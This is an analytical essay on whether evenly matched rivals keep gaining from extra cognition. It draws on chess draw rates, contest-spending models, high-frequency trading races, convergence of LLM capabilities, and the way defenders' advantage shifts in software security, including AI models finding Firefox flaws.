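In the thread *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?* on the chess-programming forum TalkChess, contributors argued over what such declines mean. Adam Hair reported that the rating gain per doubling fell much less when he excluded drawn games. He and another contributor called the decline an artefact, because better engines draw more often and draws narrow the rating gaps between them. That is fair as a claim about skill. But the decline is real for an agent that gets the prize only by winning, because its extra thinking still produces better moves but fewer extra wins.

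### Perfect play

In a game like chess or checkers, where both players see everything and chance plays no part, every position has a fixed value, either a win for one side or a draw. An optimal player never gives up any of that value. Against such an opponent, no one can do better than the value of the starting position, so a player that already achieves it gains nothing from any amount of extra cognition.

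In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that checkers ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake. In Connect Four, the largest networks that Neumann and Gros trained came within ten Elo points of a perfect solver, and their ratings then stopped rising. Nobody has proved how chess ends under perfect play, and *The future of chess*, an editorial from a computer-games journal, lists the question as unresolved.

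Players can stop gaining from extra computation even in a game that never ends in a draw. In Hex, the player who moves first always wins with perfect play. Jones's best programs won half their games against MoHex, which plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, because the two took turns going first. More computation could not have changed who won each game.

Poker is a similar case, with luck added. In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues came so close to solving heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes, that a lifetime of play would not reliably reveal the remaining flaw in their strategy. Two copies of that strategy would keep winning money from each other, each ahead about half the time, so p(1 − p) would stay at its maximum of 0.25. But there would be effectively no better strategy left to find, so the marginal return to cognition would be effectively zero. An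 even chance of winning shows that a better player would have room to do better, but not that a better player is possible.

Extra computation stops helping a perfect player only when its opponent is also perfect or nearly so. In a drawn chess position, many moves may keep the draw, but some are much harder for the opponent to answer than others. A player that never loses can still gain from studying a fallible rival's habits. The same is true in poker, where an unbeatable strategy wins less from a weak player than a strategy designed to exploit that player's mistakes.

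Elo ratings conceal this kind of gain because they assume that players can be ranked on a single scale of strength. As Jones points out, they can't represent rock-paper-scissors, where each choice beats one and loses to another. Czarnecki and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, argued that most games people actually play contain such cycles. If height represents strength and width represents the variety of strategies that beat one another in circles, the game looks like a spinning top, wide at middling strength and narrow at the highest. Two equally matched middling players can therefore gain on each other by getting stronger or by finding a style that beats the rival's, but both options run out near the highest level of play.

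### What draws do to the slope

Let d be the share of games that two equal players draw. Each then wins a share s = (1 − d)/2. Suppose one more unit of capability multiplies a player's odds of winning, as opposed to drawing or losing, by a fixed factor e^k. The algebra behind the logistic curve then applies with s in place of p:

increase in the chance of winning per unit of capability = k × s × (1 − s)

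With no draws, s is 0.5 and the slope, s(1 − s), is 0.25, as before. If nine games in ten are draws, s is 0.05 and the slope is 0.0475, about a fifth as large.

That may be too generous. If capability instead changes only the odds of winning versus losing, not the share of draws (d), a small gain matters only in games that somebody wins, and the slope at parity is (1 − d) × 0.25.

| Share of draws | Slope if capability turns draws into wins | Slope if it leaves draws alone |
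|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.19 | 0.125 |
| 90% | 0.048 | 0.025 |
| 98% | 0.010 | 0.005 |

The Stockfish matches allow a rough test of the two formulas, with each pair of games from the same opening counted as one contest. Stockfish 14 with eight minutes and Stockfish 17 with one were close to equal. Switching from unbalanced to balanced openings cut the share of pairs with a winner from 51% to 8%, a factor of 6.3, and cut Stockfish 17's lead from 46 Elo points to 7, a factor of 6.6. The formula in the last column, which makes the value of being better proportional to the share of decisive contests, predicts that the lead should shrink by a factor of about 6.3. The other formula predicts 4.9. The harsher formula, in the last column, is therefore more accurate for evenly matched players, at least for this pair of engines.

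However, the share of draws falls as one player pulls ahead, and this affects where the curve is steepest. A slightly better player usually still draws, and it has to be much better before draws start turning into wins. Under the first formula, if nine games in ten are drawn at parity, the odds of winning are 1 to 19. The chance of winning rises fastest when the player has multiplied those odds by 19, making them even, which takes a lead of about 510 points on an Elo-like scale. The curve is therefore shallow at parity and steeper on either side.

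The Stockfish table shows the same thing. In the one-minute games with balanced openings, the older version's first two doublings of thinking time each recovered about 26 points, and the third, which brought it nearly level, recovered 12. With unbalanced openings, where draws matter less, the first two recovered 38 points each and the third 42. In the ten-second games, the first two recovered 49 points each and the third 26 with balanced openings, compared with 62 each and 59 with unbalanced ones. The third doubling therefore lost about half its value with balanced openings, where most pairs near parity ended level, and little or none with unbalanced ones. If extra thinking had simply become less useful, the loss should have been similar with both kinds of opening. So when draws are common enough, a small gain can be worth less between equals than between players some way apart.

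A long match for a single prize makes up for some of this. The winner is whoever wins more of the decisive games, so if draws are independent of skill, 1,000 games with 90% draws give a slightly better player about the same chance of winning the match as 100 games with no draws. With 98% draws, it would take 5,000 games. Two chess engines can easily play that many, but the approach doesn't work for rivals that meet only a few times.

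### How often the best players draw

According to Stockfish's official FAQ, top engines draw nearly 100% of their games from balanced openings against engines of similar strength, especially with longer thinking times and powerful hardware. In *Doubling of time control*, another TalkChess thread, the chess programmer Kai Laskos had guessed that once the engine Komodo reached a certain rating, doubling its time would gain it nothing and it would draw every game against itself.

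Correspondence chess shows the change over a longer period. Its players have days for each move and now consult engines. CCLA, an American correspondence chess league, records that draws made up 26% of games in the first world championship final (1950–53), 54% in the 1999–2004 final and 93% in the 2017–19 final. Tani (2026) told the sport's international federation, in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, that more than half of the games in the 34th final had finished by August 2026, all of them draws.

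Chess games played before strong engines had winners because the players made mistakes. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, the former world champion Jon Edwards describes running his own best games from that period through a modern engine and finding serious errors in almost all of them.

The 2020–22 final, which Edwards won, seems to break the trend, with 87.5% draws. But one competitor lost 13 of his 16 games. Excluding his games, at most four of the remaining 120 had a winner, and about 97% were draws. Capability still mattered, since a player below the others' standard lost most of his games, but players who met that standard could gain almost nothing by exceeding it. Returns saturated as they did with the list of puzzles, except that here the rivals set the level at which saturation began.

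### Starting from a lopsided position

Chess engines keep improving and keep beating one another in tournaments, but the wins continue because the organisers arrange for them. The Top Chess Engine Championship ends each season with a 100-game final between its two best engines. Its organisers explain that closely matched programs with plenty of time would draw nearly 90% of games from unbiased openings, so they choose openings that favour one side, sometimes so strongly that the other can only hope for a draw. Each engine plays both sides of every opening. The organisers want to entertain their audience and to keep luck from deciding the title, since a champion in a match with 95 draws may have won only three games to its opponent's two.

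This has worked. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* lists the results of every final that Stockfish won. The two finals that ended in 2019 each had 81 draws, and the one that ended in April 2026 had 36, with 41 wins for Stockfish and 23 for its opponent.

But much of the increase in wins cancels out. If the opening is bad enough for Black, White wins whichever engine is playing White, so each engine wins one game of the pair. *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025) reports that 57 games in the 2025 final had a winner. Its account of who won which pairs implies that only about 24 of the 50 pairs favoured either engine, and that more than half of the decisive games cancelled out.

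There is a limit to what lopsided openings can achieve between equals. Suppose that the favoured side wins with probability q and otherwise draws. An engine wins the pair if it converts its own advantage and its rival fails to, which has a probability of q(1 − q). Either engine may be the one to do so, which gives:

share of pairs with a winner = 2 × q × (1 − q)

This reaches its maximum of one half when q is one half. The 2025 final, at about 48%, and the Stockfish test with unbalanced openings, at 51%, were already at the limit. But q can't stay at one half as engines approach perfection. With perfect play, each opening is either a win or a draw, so the favoured side would always win from the first kind and always draw from the second, and every pair would end level. Organisers can postpone this by looking for positions ever closer to the border between a win and a draw.

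Until then, unbalanced openings restore some of the gain from extra computation. In the one-minute Stockfish games, eight times as much computation added 118 points with unbalanced openings and 64 without them.

### Changing the game

Organisers can also score smaller advantages, as the correspondence players' federation has begun to do. Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, announced a tournament to try out a tiebreak devised by a retired physicist, Venceslav Rutar, because about 98% of games in many events were ending in draws. A win scores 5–0 and a draw with equal material 2–2, but a draw in which one side finishes with more material scores 3–1. More thinking can then improve a player's score again, as long as it can gain an extra pawn, even one that isn't enough to win the game.

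They can also make the game larger. Muller (2018) reported that programs playing against themselves drew about 16% of games in Capablanca chess, a larger variant, compared with 32% in ordinary chess. He expected the difference to last only while the programs were making mistakes, since both games start well within the range that perfect players would draw.

In Jones's experiments with Hex, each extra row and column increased the distance between random and perfect play by about 500 Elo points and multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven. Two players that had reached perfect play on the 8×8 board could therefore improve again on the 9×9. But if their computation grew by the 60% a year that Felten gives for Moore's law, they would need another row and column about every four years to keep improving, and sooner if it grew faster.

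Real contests are often open-ended in this way, because the players can add moves that nobody had thought of. This is the best reply to the argument from draws. AI systems competing over resources or influence would not be limited to a fixed game like chess, and a system that had run out of ways to gain in one kind of contest could look for another. Cognition could then be more valuable for finding a contest in which the rival still makes mistakes than for playing the existing one better.

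Tournament chess is a poor guide to whether that would happen, because the organisers choose the openings, not the players. TCEC's organisers want a winner, so they choose unbalanced openings and keep the contest fair by giving each engine the better side in turn. Two rivals without an organiser may not unbalance the game this way. A rival content with a draw has reason to keep the game as it is, and whether the other can force a change depends on what the draw protects and how easily it can be defended.

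## Does equal rivalry make both sides keep investing?

Equal rivals have more reason to invest than unequal ones, though much of what each spends only offsets the other's spending. For a fixed prize, they usually reach a level of spending at which neither gains by adding more. They keep investing beyond that level only if the prize grows, their existing capability becomes obsolete, or new capability gets cheaper.

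The earlier calculations held the rival's choice fixed. When both sides can respond, we look for an equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither side would gain by changing only its own.

### Where the spending stops

In the earlier ratio-form example, with a prize of 100 and m = 1, one more unit of spending only just paid for itself once each rival had spent 25. Both want to spend more below that point and less above it, so 25 is where they stop. For any prize V, they settle where the return on one more unit equals its cost of 1:

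V × m / (4x) = 1, so x = mV/4

The board-game exponents suggest that two Hex developers competing for a single prize by buying training computation at a fixed price would each spend about 31% of the prize's value. Two Connect Four developers would each spend about 14%, because extra computation shifts the odds less in that game.

When m = 2, each rival spends half the prize, which is all it can expect to win. The formula fails when m is above 2, because a rival that spent mV/4 would lose money on average and would do better to spend nothing. No fixed pair of amounts is then stable, so each rival has to vary its spending unpredictably. The value of the prize still limits spending, because a rival that expects to lose money can withdraw.

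With n equal rivals, each spends mV(n − 1)/n². For a prize of V = 100 and m = 1, two rivals spend 25 each, ten spend 9 each, and a hundred spend about 1 each. As the number of rivals grows, each spends less, but their total spending rises from 50 to 90 to 99, nearly the full value of the prize.

Spending can still stop. Two rivals that have each bought 25 units of lasting capability have no reason to buy a 26th for the same prize. If the price of a unit halves, each will go up to 50 units but still spend 25, so falling prices for computing power can keep both sides' capability rising on flat budgets. If the prize doubles, their spending will also double.

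### When there is no stopping point

Under the difference form, whether evenly matched sides keep investing depends on the cost of capability. The slope at parity is k/4 however capable the two sides are, so one more unit of capability always returns kV/4 to the side that adds it. Each side invests until the next unit costs that much. If the cost never reaches that level, neither side has a reason to stop while they are evenly matched.

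With the earlier numbers (k = 0.04, a prize of 400 and a cost of 1 per unit), another unit returns 4 at parity, whether both sides have 10 units or 100. But if both went past 200 units, each would spend more than its half of the prize.

In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) prove that no pair of fixed investments is stable under these conditions. If the investments are equal, either side would gain by adding a little, and if they are unequal, the side that is behind would rather leapfrog. In the example, an agent whose rival invests nothing stops at about 66 units and expects a profit of 307. The rival expects only 27, from its chance of a lucky win. By investing 132 units, it could take over the leader's position and expect a profit of about 241 after paying for them. The leader would then want to change its investment too.

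Investment again has a stopping point if each unit of capability costs enough more than the last. Suppose capability rises by one step whenever spending rises by a given percentage, as Elo ratings do with computation. The cost of the next step then grows in proportion to what the agent has already spent, until it equals the constant return. The stopping point is again mV/4, because this is the ratio form measured on a logarithmic scale. Investment in machines whose ratings rise with the logarithm of computation should therefore stop at some point, as long as the prize and the price of computation stay fixed.

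### Private gain, no common gain

Two rivals that each spend 25 on a prize of 100 have even odds and an expected profit of 25. If each had spent 1, they would have had the same odds and an expected profit of 49. But neither can make the other stop at 1. If one side then spent a second unit, its chance of winning would rise from a half to two-thirds, which is worth nearly 17. The private return on that unit is very high, although it adds nothing to the two sides' combined winnings.

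*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies this gap for AI companies, which are an analogy for rival AI systems. In its model, three companies race to build AI that outperforms human scientists. Arriving earlier improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize, and all three share the risk that fast development ends in catastrophe. If all three arrive a month sooner, their odds of winning don't change. Leaving the added risk aside, each company's expected payoff rises by 0.25%, because it collects the payoff sooner. A company that gains the month alone raises its expected payoff by 2.75%, eleven times as much.

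That ratio depends on how strongly a head start affects the prize. Gan didn't measure this strength, but chose the value that would make the three companies devote half their computing power to research. At half that value they would devote about 8%, and at double they would devote 95%, the most the model allows.

A competitor also gets the private return only if it can keep the gain from its rivals. Gan considers an ideal form of open source in which every company publishes its findings at once. No company can then get ahead by doing more research, so there is no competitive reward for moving faster. In practice, companies publish late and leave things out, which restores part of that reward. Similarly, AI systems that could inspect or copy one another's improvements might remain perfectly matched and would have little reason to improve, because parity raises the return only for a system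 that can get ahead.

### Why a lead discourages both sides

Suppose one side's spending counts for twice as much as the other's. In the ratio form with m = 1, the two still spend equal amounts, so the stronger side wins two-thirds of the time. Each spends V × p(1 − p), or about 22 for a prize of 100, compared with 25 at parity. If the stronger side's spending counts for nine times as much, each spends only 9. Both spend less because the stronger side will probably win anyway.

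The effect is larger in a race with several stages. Suppose two equal agents compete for a prize of 100, which goes to the first to win two rounds. Each agent's chance of winning a round equals its share of the total spending in that round. We can solve the race by working backward from the last round. If each agent has won one round, the next decides the full prize of 100, so each spends 25 and expects a profit of 25.

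When one agent leads by a round, it gets 100 if it wins again and falls back to a position worth 25 if it loses, so it has 75 at stake. The laggard reaches that position worth 25 if it wins and gets nothing if it loses, so it has only 25 at stake, although the prize is the same for both.

| Rounds won | One agent spends | The other spends | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 32.8 |
| 1–0 | 14.1 (leader) | 4.7 (laggard) | 18.8 |
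| 1–1 | 25 | 25 | 50 |

The laggard gives up most of its effort because catching up would only lead to an even contest in which both sides invest heavily. The leader then faces little resistance and can also ease off. Christopher Harris and John Vickers found the same pattern in a 1987 model of patent races and similar contests. In their model, the leader tries harder than the laggard, and both try harder as the gap closes.

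This makes parity rather fragile. In the example, the leader wins the second round three times in four, so a race that starts level will usually end without becoming level again. Equal rivalry can sustain investment only if something keeps restoring parity, such as imitation, new entrants, or a fresh contest in which old leads don't count.

In 2005, Philippe Aghion and colleagues looked for such effects among British companies, using patents to measure innovation. Innovation first rose and then fell as competition in an industry increased, and this pattern was more pronounced where companies were technologically close. They argue that companies level with their rivals innovate to escape a market in which nobody earns much, while laggards see too little profit in catching up. This is indirect evidence about equal rivalry, because they mainly varied the intensity of competition, not the distance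 between two rivals. Unlike contestants for one indivisible prize, companies can also leave an industry or sell different products.

### Trading by the microsecond

High-speed trading is the best-documented case of close rivals who keep investing. It is an analogy for rivalry among AI systems, because trading firms decide how much to spend. But their machines do the competing, and they compete on speed, which is one form of cognition as defined here.

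A futures contract and a fund that investors can buy like a share both track the S&P 500, an index of American shares. When the price of the futures contract jumps, the fund's price is out of date for a moment. Every trader can see the jump, so the fastest one profits by buying or selling the fund at the old price, at the expense of whoever was offering that price.

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) studied these gaps in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*. According to a summary by the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, the median gap fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit from exploiting the gaps stayed constant. A machine that reacted in 50 milliseconds would have been fast enough for the typical gap in 2005 but far too slow in 2011. Being faster than other traders was worth as much as before, even though traders had become many times faster.

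This strongly supports the claim that the odds can stay steep as both rivals improve. But the claim leaves out the size of the prize, which the traders' investment did not increase. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) later estimated that races of this kind are worth about $5 billion a year in total across the world's stock markets. Together, firms can't sensibly spend more than that on winning them, however steep the odds.

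Aquilina and colleagues measured the races directly, using nine weeks of messages from the London Stock Exchange in 2015. Ordinary market records show only successful orders, but these messages included failed attempts, so the researchers could see who lost each race and by how much. Each stock in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest companies, averaged 537 races a day. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The average race was worth about £2, which comes to roughly £100,000 a day across the index.

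Such a small margin can decide a race only because the random delays inside the exchange's own computers are usually even smaller. Those delays let the later message win about 4% of the time. If traders cut their differences to a few billionths of a second while the delays stayed the same, luck would decide more of the races and further speed would earn less. The return to speed has held up partly because exchanges process orders so precisely.

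Few firms take part. The top six won 82% of the races and accounted for 87% of the losses. Firms outside the six mostly supplied the prices that the racers picked off, providing about 58% of the offers taken in races. A small group of close rivals was thus fighting over money that came largely from participants who weren't in serious contention for it, much as the theory of discouraged laggards would predict. (The concentration could also come from the fixed cost of building a fast network, which the study's race counts can't separate from discouragement.)

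Exchanges reward speed because they process orders one at a time in order of arrival, so even if many machines react to the same news with identical technology, one of them comes first. Exchanges could change this rule. Budish and colleagues propose collecting orders over a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then trading them all together at a single price. A trader who is 10 microseconds faster would then benefit only if the news broke in the last 10 microseconds of the interval, which is one ten-thousandth of it. Otherwise, the rivals' orders would arrive in the same batch, and the traders would have to compete on price.

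Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would cut the market's cost of liquidity, roughly what investors pay to trade immediately, by 17%. So the races leave investors and traders as a group worse off, even before counting what the firms spend on radio links and specialised chips. Under batch auctions the firms would be just as evenly matched, and they would still gain from better predictions, but not from being a microsecond faster.

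### Does convergence among AI models help the argument?

AI developers are a closer analogy, though here too companies, not AI systems, choose how much to invest. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that falling returns to computation will make the capabilities of developers' models converge. It compares a leading developer, whose training budget grows about 3.6-fold a year, with a "meek" one, whose budget stays at $1,000. Both benefit from better hardware and algorithms. The paper compares their models by loss, a model's error in predicting text, which falls towards a floor as computation increases.

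Each doubling of computation removes only about 10% of the error that more computation could still remove. Under the formula, the leading developer's advantage grows for a little over three years after the two developers start level, then shrinks even though the gap in spending keeps widening.

If the odds of winning depend on the difference in loss, each successive doubling of computation improves them less, and the return on computation approaches zero. This is a more severe form of the problem with Yampolskiy's law, although such a dependence may seem to help the rivalry argument.

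Gundlach and colleagues make an exception for adversarial settings, where an agent can look for situations its opponent handles badly and a small edge may win often. In Hex, computing budgets that would leave two models nearly equal at predicting text can let one player win most games. If one player's computation grows by a factor of 3.6 a year relative to the other's, its lead increases by nearly 280 Elo points a year at the rate Jones measured. If they start level, that player would win about 83% of games after one year and 96% after two. This trend would hold until the players approached perfect play.

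In a follow-up, *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) work out which measures converge. Any measure with an upper limit does, including the score on a fixed test, but a measure that keeps rising with the logarithm of computation doesn't. They imagine two software engineers using AI. One checks the code every few hours and wants it to be correct each time, so once errors are rare, a better model makes little difference. The other wants the AI to complete the longest possible task without failing, and every cut in the error rate allows a longer one. However, halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times the training computation, so even a developer serving the second engineer may find the next improvement too expensive.

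Convergence therefore supports the rivalry argument less than it first appears to. It creates parity mainly on measures where further gains no longer matter much. Where small gains still matter, unequal budgets produce unequal rivals, and parity requires something else, such as similar budgets or copying.

Prizes awarded by rank are a partial exception. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a government contract for the model that performs best on some measure. The leading model could win every time with a minute advantage, so its developer would have reason to protect that advantage even when the models were nearly identical. This incentive depends on the test being able to detect the difference. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the amount of text an ideal observer needs to tell which of two models predicts better is inversely proportional to the gap in their loss. As the gap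 shrinks, a buyer who runs a test of fixed length will eventually be choosing almost at random.

Rivalry can also reduce the prize. *Power Couple?* (2026), a study of AI growth and renewable energy, includes a model in which two developers choose their capabilities and then their prices. Competition can make revenue respond less to capability, so each further improvement adds less revenue as both developers grow. Formulas that assume a fixed prize leave out this effect. Whether it weakens the overall incentive to invest depends on how much a developer would earn by pulling ahead of its rival, because in Aghion's account low profits at parity also drive evenly matched companies to innovate.

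### What developers do when a rival is strong

Raman and colleagues used ratings from LM Arena, a site where users compare the answers of two AI models and vote for the better one, to test how developers behave. Their data run from March 2024 to September 2026. The field became much more crowded between July 2024 and September 2026. The rating gap between the top model and the tenth fell by 53%, the gap to the fiftieth fell by 66%, and the number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold.

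Raman and colleagues then looked at 106 occasions on which one of 12 developers replaced its best model, comparing ratings in eight categories such as coding, mathematics and creative writing. Developers improved more in categories where they had been further behind the best rival, by about 4.8 points for every extra ten points they trailed. Errors in the old model's rating could create this pattern falsely, because if a model is rated too low by chance, it seems further behind and its successor seems more improved. The researchers corrected for this and found that it accounted for little of the effect.

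A developer can trail because its own model is weak or because its rival's is strong, and the rivalry argument holds only if the rival's strength matters. When Raman and colleagues separated the two, the developer's own weakness explained the pattern. For a given strength of its old model, a developer's next model was about 0.8 points weaker when the rival was ten points stronger, with a standard error of 1.2. This is no evidence that strong rivals spur developers on, though it doesn't rule out a small positive effect of up to about 1.5 points for every ten points of rival strength.

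Even a developer with no competitors would have reason to work on its weak areas first, because the easiest improvements may be there.

The result is weaker evidence against rivalry than it may seem, though. The comparison removes whatever affected all the developers in the same quarter, so it would miss the effect if fear of the leader made everyone work harder on everything. The ratings also measure what developers achieved, not what they spent, so a company that doubled its budget to answer a strong rival but gained little would look just like one that hadn't reacted.

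## Can an advantage for the defender make extra capability worth little?

A defender's advantage can make extra capability worth little, as long as the attacker gets only a few tries. If keeping something is much easier than taking it, an equally capable attacker usually fails, and a small improvement on either side changes the odds very little. The advantage gradually disappears when an attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once. Most of the evidence comes from computer security, where the outcome also depends on whether anyone responds to an attack and whether defenders repair flaws faster than new ones appear.

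### A weight on the defender's side

The ratio form, in which only the ratio of the two capabilities matters, needs one change. Let x be the attacker's capability, y the defender's, and w a weight for how much easier defence is:

probability that an attack succeeds = x^m / (x^m + w × y^m)

At parity, the attacker's chance of success is 1/(1 + w). An attack succeeds half the time when w = 1, meaning the defender has no advantage, one time in ten when w = 9, and one time in a hundred when w = 99. On a logarithmic scale of capability, the slope is still m × p(1 − p). With m = 1, it is 0.25 when w = 1, 0.09 when w = 9 and about 0.01 when w = 99. A 1% improvement by the attacker therefore raises its chance of success by a quarter of a percentage point when w = 1, but by about a hundredth of a point when w = 99. The same improvement by the defender lowers the attacker's chance by the same amount,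 so a larger w reduces the return for both.

Spending also falls, as it did when one side's spending counted for more than the other's. If the prize is worth 100 to each side, each spends 25 when w = 1 and about 1 when w = 99.

If each of two equal AI systems holds something the other wants, each has to attack and defend, and general cognition helps with both. With w = 9 and equal prizes, the slopes for attack and defence add up to 0.18, still well below the 0.5 they would reach if defenders had no advantage.

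The weight w moves the steep part of the curve away from parity. With w = 9 and m = 1, the odds are even when the attacker is nine times as capable as the defender. An attacker that starts equal to the defender raises its chance of success from 10% to 18% by doubling its capability, and to 53% by multiplying it by ten. An advantage of this size discourages small improvements but still leaves a reason to attempt a breakthrough. With w = 99, even a tenfold gain raises the attacker's chance to only 9%.

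### One success in many tries

Suppose the attacker can try n times, each try succeeds independently with probability p, and one success is enough. Its overall chance is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A small increase in p raises P by n(1 − p)^(n−1) times as much. Multiplying this by the slope of a single try, p(1 − p), gives the slope for the whole series:

increase in P per unit of capability (logarithmic scale, m = 1) = n × p × (1 − p)^n

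The table shows the result for equal rivals when w = 99, so that each try has a 1% chance.

| Tries | Chance of at least one success | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.09 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 0.37 |
| 300 | 95.1% | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 0.0004 |

With a hundred tries, a small improvement is worth about 1.5 times what it is in a single contest with even odds, so repetition more than cancels the defender's 99-fold advantage. A small improvement is worth the most when the attacker can expect about one success. Beyond that point its value falls sharply, because some try will succeed anyway. To keep an equally capable attacker's overall chance of success at 1% across a hundred tries, the defender would need an advantage of about 10,000-fold.

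Real tries are rarely independent. If an attack fails because the target has no flaw of the kind the attacker is looking for, repeating it won't help. A failed try may also give the attacker away. Suppose each failure carries a probability c that the defender notices and shuts the attacker out for good. An attacker with no other limit on its tries will eventually either succeed or get caught, and its odds of success are:

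p / [(1 − p) × c] = x / (w × c × y)

This is the weighted formula with m = 1 and a weight of w × c instead of w. If w = 99 and the defender catches one failed attempt in ten, the weight is 9.9, the attacker succeeds about 9% of the time, and the slope is 0.08. If the defender never catches anyone, the attacker is certain to succeed eventually. A defender's advantage therefore persists over repeated attempts only if each attempt is risky or expensive for the attacker.

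Layers of defense also help. If an attack must get through two separate barriers that each stop it nine times in ten, it succeeds 1% of the time, and the slope falls from 0.09 to 0.018.

### Attack first, defence later

So far the weight has been a constant, but it may change as both sides grow. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, studied what happens when attackers and defenders increase their investment together. One of their models concerns software flaws. The attacker benefits from every flaw that it finds and the defender doesn't, because the defender repairs the flaws it knows about. Let N be the total number of flaws, A the number the attacker finds and D the number the defender finds. If each side's finds are a random selection, then:

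flaws only the attacker knows = A × (1 − D/N)

For a program with 100 flaws and two equally capable sides, the formula gives these figures:

| Flaws each side finds | Known only to the attacker | Attacker's gain from finding one more | Attacker's loss if the defender finds one more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At low levels of investment, the two sides mostly find different flaws, so growth on both sides helps the attacker. Past the halfway point, the defender has repaired most of the flaws the attacker finds, so further growth on both sides helps the defender. The attacker's return falls steadily from the start, while the defender's return rises until the defender has found the last flaw and then drops to zero.

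Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of ground invasion, which is only an analogy for AI systems. The defender spreads its troops along a front with ten possible points of attack. The attacker concentrates its troops and needs a two-to-one advantage wherever it strikes. One unit is the largest force that can usefully fight at a single point. When each side has one unit, 0.8 units of the attacker's force break through. When each has two, 1.2 units break through, and when each has five, none do, because the defender can hold every point.

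The pattern follows whenever the defender can cover every point of attack, full coverage of a point stops attacks there, and partial coverage leaves gaps worth exploiting until then. Missile defence probably doesn't meet these conditions. If each interceptor has a 90% chance of stopping its missile, then on average one missile gets through when each side fires ten, and ten get through when each side fires a hundred. To stop them all, the defender would need something like a wall of interceptors, and Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that it could build one, because the interceptors would get in one another's way. In such a contest, growth on both sides keeps helping the attacker.

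Even for software, the average number of flaws can mislead, because an attacker may need only one. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side has a 99% chance of finding any given one. On average, the attacker will know of about one flaw that the defender has missed. Its chance of knowing at least one is 63%, because each of the 100 flaws gives it about a 1% chance. A defender that has found 99% of the flaws is therefore close to the point where a small improvement matters most. To cut the attacker's chance to 1%, the defender has to find 99.99% of them.

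These figures are based on the assumption that the two sides find flaws independently. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that overlap between the flaws they find favours the defender. Two AI systems with similar training might find nearly the same flaws, leaving the attacker few that the defender hadn't already repaired. The attacker would then gain more from using a different search method than from a slight improvement in capability.

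### Can defenders run out of flaws to fix?

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser, predicts in *The zero-days are numbered* an end to zero-days, which are security flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about. Firefox 148, released in February 2026, included fixes for 22 security flaws that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had found. An early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, then found 271 more, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. According to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined.

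Mozilla argues that attackers used to have the advantage because they could spend months of expert work looking for a single flaw, while defenders had to find every flaw. Once machines can find any flaw an expert can, finding flaws is easy for everyone and that advantage disappears. Mozilla adds that an elite human researcher could have found any of the flaws. Firefox is complex, but its engineers built it in separate parts so that people could reason about it, and Mozilla concludes that its defects are finite.

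The numbers show that a well-staffed defender can work through its stock of flaws very quickly. They are weaker evidence that the stock is running out, because the stronger model found twelve times as many flaws as the weaker one, though Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time. The overlap between independent searches would be better evidence of how many flaws remain. If two searches each find 100 flaws and 50 are the same, each has found about half of what the other found, which suggests a total of around 200. If nearly all were the same, few would be left, unless both searchers tended to miss the same flaws, as similar AI models might.

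New code also adds flaws to the finite stock. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect a decisive advantage for defence only if defenders find the great majority of flaws and do so faster than programmers add new ones. Mozilla acknowledges in a footnote that if AI writes more of the code, programs may become too complicated for people to understand, and flaws may increase as fast as the ability to find them.

Suppose programmers add ten serious flaws a month and each stays open for three months on average. About 30 are then open at any time, however many the defenders have fixed in the past. If AI found every new flaw immediately but each repair took two weeks to write, test and reach users, about five would still be open at any time. Attackers would then be racing to use each flaw before its repair arrived. Extra speed stays valuable in such a race, as it did for the high-speed traders, unless the defender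 becomes so fast that attackers have no time to use the flaws.

Repairing flaws takes longer than finding them. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) describes how Mozilla mobilised several engineering teams, much as it would for an emergency, to deal with more than a hundred bug reports from the February search. Many open-source projects have small teams and few security staff. Once repairs are the bottleneck, finding flaws faster does little for the defender and may help the attacker a lot. However, the same article reports that an attacker would have had to combine the Firefox flaws with others to exploit them. When defences are layered in this way, a single missed flaw is often not enough for an attack.

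*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a study of organisations that lag behind in security, objects that defence gains the upper hand only if the defenders, in this case companies, invest in it. This objection has less force for an AI system guarding its own resources against an equal, since such a system would have every reason to invest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists as an open question whether better tools for finding flaws will help defenders more than attackers overall.

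### Attackers that wear the defence down

An attacker can also work on the weight itself. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, adds this to the weighted ratio form. In the model, q₀ is the chance of a breach before either side uses AI, h is the factor by which AI strengthens the attack, d is the defender's investment in AI, s is how much information its detection system can use, and δ is how effective that investment is:

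chance of a breach = q₀h / [q₀h + (1 − q₀)(1 + δ × d × s)]

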